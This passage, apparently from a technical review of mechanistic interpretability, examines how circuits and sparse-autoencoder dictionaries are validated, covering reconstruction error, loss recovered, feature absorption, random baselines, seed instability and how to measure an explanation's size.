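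Causal scrubbing has a similar problem, although it needs no alignment map. Before testing a hypothesis, researchers may rewrite the network's graph in any form that gives the same output on every input. They need to do this to express hypotheses about directions in activation space, but Chan and colleagues call this freedom one of the method's biggest theoretical problems.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, regard a successful match as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a network implements an algorithm. They instead test whether two networks use the same algorithm, without identifying it. Their method creates variants of each network by changing parts that are irrelevant to the task, so the variants should use the same algorithm as the original. It then checks whether the two networks' activations are as similar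 to each other as to those of the variants. The score is near 1 if they are and near 0 if not.

To check the method, they wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10, and built 100 networks for each. Four algorithms sort the list and two count its elements. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the IOI task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. However, the method measures similarity with linear maps, so it also depends on an assumption about how networks store information.

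### Axioms for a mechanistic explanation

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, approach the problem by listing conditions that an explanation should meet. They borrow from program analysis, where researchers describe a program's behaviour with simplified values. An explanation breaks the network's computation into steps, and comes with translations from activations to simplified values and back. Four of their axioms, each of which may fail on a small share of inputs, are roughly as follows:

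- Prefix equivalence: at every step, the translated activations match the values the explanation reaches from the original input.
- Component equivalence: each step of the explanation, starting from the network's own translated activations, gives the same result as the network's step.
- Prefix replaceability: replacing everything up to a given step with the explanation leaves the network's output unchanged.
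- Component replaceability: replacing a single step with the explanation leaves the output unchanged.

Checking each step as well as the final output makes it harder for errors at different steps to cancel out unnoticed. The axioms also require researchers to state how the network encodes each value, which causal scrubbing does not.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to an existing explanation of a transformer that does modular addition, in which totals wrap around like hours on a clock. They also analysed a transformer trained on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula made up of two-term conditions. They concluded that the first layer parses the formula into these conditions and the second layer evaluates the formula under different choices of values.

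These four axioms do not guarantee completeness. One explanation of the OR network is "A = X, and the output is A", with a translation back into activations that always sets B to 0. This explanation predicts A and the output correctly, and replacing either step of the network with the explanation's version leaves the output unchanged. It therefore satisfies all four axioms without mentioning B, just as the circuit {A} passes a sufficiency test under zero ablation.

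## What a small reconstruction error shows

The tests described so far apply to circuits or algorithms that researchers propose for a single task. A dictionary of features covers far more than one task, and researchers usually judge it first by how accurately it reconstructs the network's activations.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a list *z* of feature activations, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results to get the reconstruction *x̂*:

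*z* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *c*

Training sets the numbers in *E*, *D*, *b* and *c*. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, and each column of *D* is one feature's direction. In the standard design, training minimises the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *zₘ*)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, pushes most feature activations to zero, and λ sets its strength.

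The penalty also lowers the activations of features that should be active. Suppose *x* consists of one feature with strength 1, and the dictionary contains exactly the right direction. Training then minimises (1 − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is smallest at *z* = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the feature's activation is 0.9 and the reconstruction is 10% too small. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by replacing the penalty with TopK, which keeps only the *k* largest feature activations for each input.

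The usual measure of accuracy is explained variance:

1 − (average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) / (average of ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²)

Here *x̄* is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. Some papers report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 1 minus this score.

### Running the network on the reconstruction

Explained variance gives equal weight to equally large errors, whether or not later layers use the part of the activation that is wrong. Researchers therefore also run the rest of the network on the reconstruction and measure how much its predictions worsen. The result is the loss recovered:

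(L(ablated) − L(reconstruction)) / (L(ablated) − L(original))

This resembles the causal scrubbing score, except that the baseline is the loss after ablating the whole activation. The choice of ablation affects the result, as these invented numbers show:

| Ablation | Original loss | Loss with reconstruction | Ablated loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3.0 | 3.2 | 10 | 97% |
| Mean | 3.0 | 3.2 | 6 | 93% |

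The dictionary is the same in both rows. Setting the residual stream to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction can score highly by comparison.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues proposed a stricter scale, based on how much training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as the network running on the reconstruction. Their largest sparse autoencoder had 16 million features and reconstructed activations from GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but GPT-4 running on the reconstruction only matched the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

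Both figures can be true because loss falls slowly as compute grows. In the invented example, if a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.2, then a rise from 3.0 to 3.2 makes the model only as good as one trained with a tenth of the compute. Expressing the damage as lost compute makes it easier to judge, but this still measures only the average quality of the predictions.

### What the leftover error contains

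If the leftover error were random noise, a dictionary could be complete without reproducing it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* investigates this by splitting the error into three parts: features absent from the dictionary, error that a linear function of the original activation can predict, and the nonlinear remainder. It also finds that the error levels off above zero as dictionaries grow. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern and suggested that activations may contain unstructured noise or other kinds of structure.

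Some of the error comes from the choice of training data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares general-purpose dictionaries for Google's Gemma-2-9b with dictionaries trained on clinical text. The general-purpose dictionaries left more error that a linear function could predict, which suggests they missed features they could have represented. The clinical dictionaries left less error, and a larger share of it was nonlinear.

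The average error can also be small when a rare feature is missing. For example, if a feature has strength 10 but appears on only one token in 10,000, leaving it out adds 10² / 10,000 = 0.01 to the average squared error. If the total variance is 100, explained variance can still be 99.99%.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

One way to handle the leftover error is to show it in the explanation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) do this in attribution graphs, which trace how a model produced its output on a single prompt. They studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

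Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. In the cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later layers.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. When it replaced all the MLPs, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, since the original model completed them correctly with less than 80% confidence. The disagreement is still large, partly because errors in early layers disturb the inputs to later ones.

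To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the reconstruction error for each MLP output back as a fixed value. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token position draws on the others. The corrected model then matches the original's output exactly, but only because they added the errors back. Each error appears in the graph as an error node, which influences other nodes but has no inputs, so nobody can trace where the error came from.

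Two scores measure how much the graph depends on these nodes. Calculating either score starts with scaling the strengths of each node's incoming connections so that they add up to 1.

- The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or prompt tokens instead of error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that one can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens through features.

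Suppose a token activates one feature, which activates a second, which produces the output. If each step takes 90% of its input from the previous one and 10% from an error node, the completeness score is 0.9. The replacement score is 0.9³, or about 0.73, and with six steps it would be 0.53.

The table gives scores for one prompt, on which the 18-layer model predicts "telephone". Per-layer transcoders, whose features each contribute to only one layer, serve as a comparison.

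| Features from | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Per-layer transcoders tend to produce longer chains, which helps explain why their replacement score is so much lower. Scores also fall when researchers simplify a graph, because the nodes they remove count as errors. On another prompt, simplifying a graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70.

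A more accurate dictionary can improve both the replacement and completeness scores. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model. When every layer had the same number of active features, the unexplained variance was below 4% in the last layer but above 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting training divide a fixed total of active features among the layers lowered the average unexplained variance from 27.64% to 27.07%. The resulting transcoder had a lower error than the standard design they tested, and its graphs had higher replacement and completeness scores.

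Despite its name, the completeness score does not test completeness, and Ameisen and colleagues themselves describe both scores as soft measures of sufficiency. The scores leave out at least three things:

- **How attention patterns form.** When a model completes a repeated phrase, as induction heads do, the graph shows which earlier word it copied. It does not show why the model attended to that word, which is the main step in the computation.
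- **Inactive features.** Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which features for familiar names suppress. The suppression helps explain why the model answers, but the graph includes only active features by default.
- **Whether the mechanisms match.** A transcoder could reproduce every MLP output in its training data by a different method. When the researchers changed a feature, the effects in the original and the corrected model were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew over subsequent layers.

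A high score also doesn't require a readable explanation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that a graph made of all the model's MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.0, because it leaves no error.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Researchers use synthetic data built from known features to test whether dictionaries that reconstruct activations accurately also contain the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features, and added up about 20 of them, with varying strengths, to make each activation. They then trained four SAE designs with 3,200 dictionary entries and a target of 20 active entries, matching the numbers used to build the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8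 with it (1 means the same direction).

All features were equally common in the simple setting. Three of the designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, which the researchers attribute to its strict limit on active entries for each input.

In the more realistic, long-tailed setting, a few features were common and most were rare. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

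An explained variance of 0.7 leaves a substantial error, so these results do not show that reconstruction can be nearly perfect when the sparsity is right but the features are wrong. On a second synthetic benchmark, with correlated features and a target of 20 active entries, the designs with higher explained variance also had entries closer to the true features. TopK scored highest on both measures and Matryoshka lowest.

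Korznikov and colleagues also tested real activations, mainly from Gemma-2-2B. They compared normal SAEs with three versions that had random parts:

- a frozen decoder, in which the dictionary directions stay random;
- a soft-frozen decoder, in which each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point;
- a frozen encoder, in which random directions determine when each feature becomes active, although training can adjust the thresholds.

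The table shows results for BatchTopK with 160 active features. Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept, such as a text's language. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
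| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE's features were also about as easy to describe as those of the fully trained SAE. A language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict which texts would activate the feature. These predictions were 88% accurate for the soft-frozen SAE and 90% accurate for the fully trained one.

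The paper's claim that its baselines match trained SAEs is too strong for reconstruction. Fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, across three sets of activations from two models. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it may sound. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of about 0.6 to an unrelated target, so training can move it far towards a real feature. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.69, but the causal editing score fell only to 0.68. The random versions are therefore useful baselines. If a new dictionary barely outperforms them on a measure, that measure provides little evidence that training found meaningful features.

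In other synthetic experiments, dictionaries had very small reconstruction errors but learned the wrong features. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained TopK dictionaries on a toy network that represents 22 known features in eight dimensions. A feature counted as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with a dictionary entry was at least 0.9.

| Active entries (*k*) | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
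|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.00031 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.00060 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.00166 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.01064 | 100% |

The dictionary that recovered every feature had 34 times the reconstruction error of the one that recovered the fewest. A dictionary with 13 entries can accurately rebuild an eight-dimensional vector even if the entries don't point in the right directions. Even an entry that matches a feature's direction may be of limited use for detecting that feature. In one well-trained dictionary, 2 of the 22 matched entries never became active when their feature was present.

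*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a similar result with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. The 200 SAEs trained with an L1 penalty reconstructed their inputs nearly perfectly, but none recovered all the features. At best, an average of 3.6% of features had an entry of their own that matched them with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. None of another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more common optimisation method, recovered all the features either.

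However, the share of entries active at once in the main experiment's SAEs was 10 to 28 times the share the true features required. SAEs with 256 entries typically had between 75 and 123 active, counting even very weak activations, so it is unsurprising that they could accurately reconstruct a 64-dimensional vector. Plascencia's result is a warning against interpreting a small error without checking sparsity, and it may not apply to designs that directly limit the number of active entries.

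### Exact reconstructions that are not unique

Limiting the number of active features does not always determine which features an SAE learns. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied extremely large values that language models produce in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Because of these values, a single direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they tested.

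A dictionary can rebuild a signal along one direction in many ways. Suppose the signal is (10, 0). One feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 10 rebuilds it exactly. So do two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with activation 6.25, because their second coordinates cancel. Other angles work too, so there are infinitely many exact solutions. An L1 penalty favours the single feature, since its activation of 10 is less than the pair's total of 12.5. TopK treats the two solutions equally as long as both stay within its limit on active features, which is one reason repeated training runs can produce different features.

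These features can look important for the wrong reason. Ablating one member of the pair leaves (5, −3.75), which halves the main signal and creates an error in the second coordinate. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each important feature that lay outside the main direction. This caused 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing the whole feature. Much of the damage came from breaking a cancellation, as in the cancelling-pair network.

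The main direction also inflates explained variance. If it accounts for 99.9% of the variance, a dictionary that reproduces only that direction scores 99.9%. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. Removing that direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards reduced this remaining error by 33.9%. In the other models tested, the reduction was between 0.8% and 4.9%.

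### What a small error does establish

A small reconstruction error on new text shows that the dictionary preserves most of the variation in the activations on that kind of text. If the network's loss also barely rises when it runs on the reconstruction, the feature activations contain nearly everything later layers need to produce the network's usual predictions. This is evidence that the whole dictionary is sufficient at that layer. A circuit that uses only some of the dictionary's features needs a separate test, and so does a network in which dictionaries replace several layers at once.

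Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't determine how the network divides a computation among its nodes. In the OR network, nodes A and B both copy the input X, so their activations are always (0, 0) or (1, 1). A dictionary with the single feature (1, 1) reconstructs them exactly, and so does one with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both have an explained variance of 1 and recover all of the loss. The first is smaller and correctly shows that the nodes carry X, but only the second shows that X reaches the output by two routes.

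## Whether sparse dictionaries find the network's own features

Many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations, so researchers need another criterion for choosing among them, usually sparsity. If a dictionary can rebuild each activation from only a few features, those features seem more likely to be the properties that the network itself represents. Researchers therefore use sparsity to choose among dictionaries as they use minimality to choose among circuits.

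### Three ways to keep a dictionary small

A sparse dictionary has few features active at once. One might also want few features in total, or features too simple to break down further, but these aims can conflict. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes.

| Dictionary | Entries | Active for a blue square |
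|---|---|---|
| One feature per colour and one per shape | 6 | 2 |
| One feature per combination | 9 | 1 |

The first dictionary is shorter and its features are simpler, but the second is sparser. An SAE with room for nine entries can therefore improve its sparsity by learning "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square".

Two properties that usually occur together create the same incentive. Suppose their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each has strength 1 when present. Out of 100 inputs, 90 have both properties, five have only the first and five only the second. The table compares dictionaries with no constant term.

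| Dictionary | Most features allowed at once | Average number active | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two true features | 2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| The two true features | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| One merged feature, (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If only one feature may be active per input, the true dictionary has to drop a property from 90 inputs, with a squared error of 1 each. The merged feature reconstructs those 90 inputs exactly and has a squared error of 0.5 on each of the other ten, so its total error is lower even though it isn't one of the true features. An L1 penalty also favours the merged feature when both properties are present, because its activation of 1.41 is less than the true features' total of 2.

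### How many features should be active

SAEs learn merged features in practice too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAES on synthetic activations built from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. When they allowed only five active features, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the correct features had an error of 4.88. They also prove that when the limit is below the true number of active features, small changes to the correct dictionary can lower the error, so training moves away from that dictionary even if it starts there.

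Even a slightly low limit made the SAE mix features. In a smaller experiment, one feature tended to occur with each of four others, and two features were active on average. Lowering the limit from 2 to 1.8 made the SAE mix the first feature's direction into the other four. If the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, the SAE mixed in a negative amount of it. Limits that were too high also mixed some features but left many others correct.

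Nobody knows the true number of features active at once in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from how similar the dictionary's directions are to each other, since directions that mix in the same property are more similar. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this similarity jumped when the SAE's number of active features fell below about 200. SAEs near that value were also the best at identifying known concepts. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active features, even for large models. The method is better at ruling out numbers that are too low than at finding the best one, because similarity sometimes changes little over a wide range.

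### Splitting and absorption

As dictionaries grow, a general feature often splits into more specific ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate features for words starting with "L" and "l" in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. This kind of splitting is fairly harmless, because a researcher can easily recognise both parts.

Absorption is harder to notice. It can occur when one property implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". The SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to its feature for "short" and leave the general "starts with S" feature inactive on that word. The reconstruction is equally good with one fewer active feature.

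Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in which a general property was present on 25% of inputs and a specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. An SAE that learned the true features would have an average of 0.30 active per input. The SAE instead learned a general feature that switched off whenever the specific one was active, which lowers the average to 0.25. When the properties occurred independently, the same kind of SAE recovered them perfectly.

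In Gemma-2-2B, one feature seemed to detect words starting with "S" but was inactive on "short", where a feature for "short" was active instead. The "short" feature pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but it activated about five times as strongly as the general feature usually did, so it supplied a similar amount of that information. Ablating it strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant effect after the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

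The study found absorption in every SAE it tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. Anyone using a feature affected by absorption as a detector would miss cases without warning. However, the study measured absorption only for first letters. The cleanest first-letter features came from SAEs with about 25 to 100 active features, well below the 200 that did best on a broad set of concepts, so the best number of active features may differ between concepts.

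### Different sizes and different random seeds

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its members breaks down into simpler ones). They tested completeness and atomicity on GPT-2 small, using SAEs with 768 to 98,304 entries.

One way to test whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is complete is to add features to it from a larger one. In one experiment, the added features that were unlike anything in the smaller SAE usually reduced its error, so they carried information it had missed. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768, including a feature for "make sure".

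"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether features are atomic by training a second SAE on the directions in a 49,152-entry dictionary. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 features. The direction for "Einstein" broke down into features for science, famous people and Germany, among others. Given descriptions of such components, a language model picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time.

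This is good evidence that the larger dictionary contains combinations, but the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The remaining 45% might include something specific to Einstein. Also, writing a direction as a sum of others does not prove that the network builds it that way.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether SAE training finds a unique set of features. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 entries on the same MLP of Pythia 160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. An algorithm then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. A feature counted as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature and both cosine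 similarities were at least 0.7.

By this standard, the SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a written description predicted well when it would be active. Its counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single SAE is therefore likely to miss some interpretable features that another run would have found.

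Overlap also increased with longer training and decreased with more entries or more active features. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 had found over 90% of features shared. But agreement between runs does not show that the features are right, since the same bias towards merged features could affect every run.

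### Readable features in random networks

Researchers often support a dictionary by showing that people or language models can describe its features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this evidence by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. As a control, they fed trained models fresh random noise in place of each token.

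A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge whether the words highlighted in a text were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model tested, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models.

A random network can produce readable features because text already has a sparse structure, which random weights may largely preserve. If every occurrence of "the" starts as the same vector, a feature for "the" can remain after many random transformations. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests they represent more abstract properties.

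The study shows that readable features are weak evidence of what training put into a network. The partly random dictionaries described earlier support this conclusion, since they scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several measures. The study doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks, and its authors don't claim that it does.

### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a network could have one correct list of features even though SAEs disagree about it. They postulate that every activation has the form

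*f*(*x*) = *z*₁(*x*)*a*₁ + *z*₂(*x*)*a*₂ + … + *z*_M(*x*)*a*_M

The *a*'s are fixed directions and the *z*'s are their strengths on input *x*. No strength is negative, and at most K of the M strengths are above zero. The directions must also be distinct enough to satisfy

‖*Av*‖ ≥ γ‖*v*‖

for some fixed γ > 0 and every list of numbers *v* with at most 2K non-zero entries, where the columns of *A* are the directions. This guarantees that two different combinations of up to K features never produce the same activation.

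The uniqueness theorem strongly limits the alternatives to this dictionary among those that describe every activation exactly and have similarly distinct directions. No other such dictionary can have both the same number of entries, M, and the same limit on active features, K. None can have a limit below K, and any with fewer than M entries must allow at least 2K active features.

But the theorem requires the inputs to be "rich". For every set of K features, there must be inputs that activate only those features, with strengths so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional spaces contains them all. The example of two properties violates this condition because its strengths are always 1. All the activations therefore lie along three lines, and a dictionary with three entries needs only one active entry per input. If the strengths varied independently, the merged direction would no longer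 fit every input. The coloured shapes violate the condition too, because no shape is both red and blue. Ordinary text probably also lacks many combinations, so the theorem may not apply exactly to real language models.

Real dictionaries are also too short and only approximate. Peng and colleagues' "recovery principle" covers these, as long as the dictionary has the right limit K and an error within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature *i* is active, and let T(*m*) be the sum of these shares for all features outside the *m* most common. A dictionary with *m* entries recovers feature *i* if

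*p*ᵢ ≥ C × T(*m*)

where C is a constant that does not depend on *m* or M. As the dictionary grows, T(*m*) shrinks, so the dictionary recovers the most common features first and then rarer ones.

If the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*², a dictionary with 10,000 entries is guaranteed to recover only on the order of 100 features, though in simulations, dictionaries recovered many more. The principle also assumes that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other.

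A separate theorem deals with properties that imply others, as "dog" and "cat" imply "pet". With room for only one feature, an SAE learns a mixture that is active for all pets. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", with no separate feature for "pet". With room for three, it can learn a feature for each property. On this account, a large enough dictionary can avoid splitting. Even then, only the set of inputs that activate each feature is fixed. The directions are not unique, because the SAE can subtract some of the "pet" direction from "dog" and compensate with a stronger "pet" activation.

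### Testing the theory

The theory predicts that many features in small dictionaries persist in all larger ones, that dictionaries trained on different data share the features common in both datasets, and that large enough dictionaries contain both general and specific features. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on 90 million texts.

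In dictionaries with 4,096 entries, 72.6% of directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. Comparing when features were active, instead of their directions, gave 59.7% and 66.4%. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

Dictionaries trained on different data sets shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Some pairs of data sets had texts in common, which could raise the overlap. For comparison, principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, produced a median overlap of 1% and a maximum of 15%, so similar data alone cannot easily explain the higher overlap between sparse dictionaries.

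They tested the third prediction on letter prefixes, places and biological species. On average, both general and specific features matched the known categories best in the two largest dictionaries. The table shows one case from the Gemini embedding model, giving the share of inputs with each prefix that activated the best feature for "a".

| Entries | Active features allowed | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
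|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The general feature split and then returned, and the largest dictionary also had separate features for the four longer prefixes. However, that dictionary also allowed four times as many active features. When the smaller dictionaries had the same limit, the general feature no longer disappeared. The limit on active features therefore seems to have caused the splitting in this case, more than the number of entries did.

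### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides can accept that small dictionaries are incomplete, that a low limit on active features produces merged features, and that SAEs find common features more reliably than rare ones. Even with the right size and sparsity target, most of the SAE designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested missed nearly all the rarer features. The recovery principle guarantees success only for dictionaries whose error is close to the lowest possible, and training may not find such a dictionary.

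The main disagreement is over whether larger dictionaries would converge on a single set of features. Leask and colleagues' large dictionaries had only about 42 to 44 active features on average. Peng and colleagues could reply that this was too few, which would explain why "Einstein" was a combination. Leask and colleagues increased the number of entries but kept the sparsity penalty fixed, so their results do not rule this out. But Paulo and Belrose found that allowing more active features made SAEs agree less, which is hard to explain if a low limit is the main cause of instability.

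The percentages are also not directly comparable. Paulo and Belrose required both the encoder and the decoder to match, while the figure of about 70% is based on decoder directions alone. Directions alone can mislead in real networks as well as toy ones. In a published SAE for GPT-2 small, Bal found matching directions for seven concepts, but one of the matched features was never active when its concept was present. A match also doesn't mean that two features are identical. A similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so two features that both match a third could be perpendicular to each other, although chance matches at this level are very unlikely in thousands of dimensions.

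The models also differ. An embedding model's vector summarises a text for other programs to use, while activations inside a language model feed into later layers. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next test. Their experiments compare dictionaries that differ in size or training data, so they do not directly address the finding about random seeds.

Some of the disagreement between SAEs may come from too little training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from 5 million, 25 million or 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched those of the 500-million-token SAE rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. With 5 million tokens, the loss recovered was already close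 to that of the 500-million-token SAE, so good reconstruction took much less data than stable features.

More data may not make SAEs converge on the same features, since Paulo and Belrose's SAEs shared only 42% of their features after eight billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues prove that runs with different amounts of data do converge under four conditions. One condition is that all the best solutions contain the same features, which is the point in dispute, so the theorem cannot settle it.

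They also cite a finding that features which change with the random seed contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small groups of dimensions that are reproducible across seeds. Different SAEs may therefore agree on which dimensions carry some information but divide them into features differently.

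## How to measure the size of an explanation

Researchers must decide what to count before they can choose the smallest circuit or the sparsest dictionary. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, or 18%, but only 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs. Those heads contain about 5.1 million weights, and the MLPs that the explanation leaves intact contain another 57 million. A circuit with one connection between two of these MLPs would look simple in a diagram but include 9.4 million weights.

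Counting features raises a similar problem, since a feature for the word "the" and a feature that takes a paragraph to describe each count as one. Researchers have therefore proposed other units, including neurons, parts of the weights, bits, and steps in a proof.

### Neurons as the unit

Neurons are already part of the network, so researchers can count them without first training a dictionary. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B for a circuit that was almost perfectly sufficient and necessary for subject-verb agreement. This number depended on their search method. When they scored each unit's contribution with integrated gradients, a standard method, circuits of neurons were somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. A newer method called RelP, which replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations, closed the gap. The size of the smallest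 circuit a search finds is therefore only an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit that exists.

The same kind of circuit looks much larger when measured in weights or connections instead of neurons. Each neuron in this model has 12,288 weights, so 200 neurons have about 2.5 million. When Arora and colleagues selected connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a sufficiency score above 0.8.

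Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their search selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. This supports the roles they gave those groups, but it doesn't show that the other 234 neurons are unnecessary. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

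Researchers at Goodfire make a stronger case for neurons. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately, and estimates that roughly 90% of these "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These shares depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which could count as one job or several.

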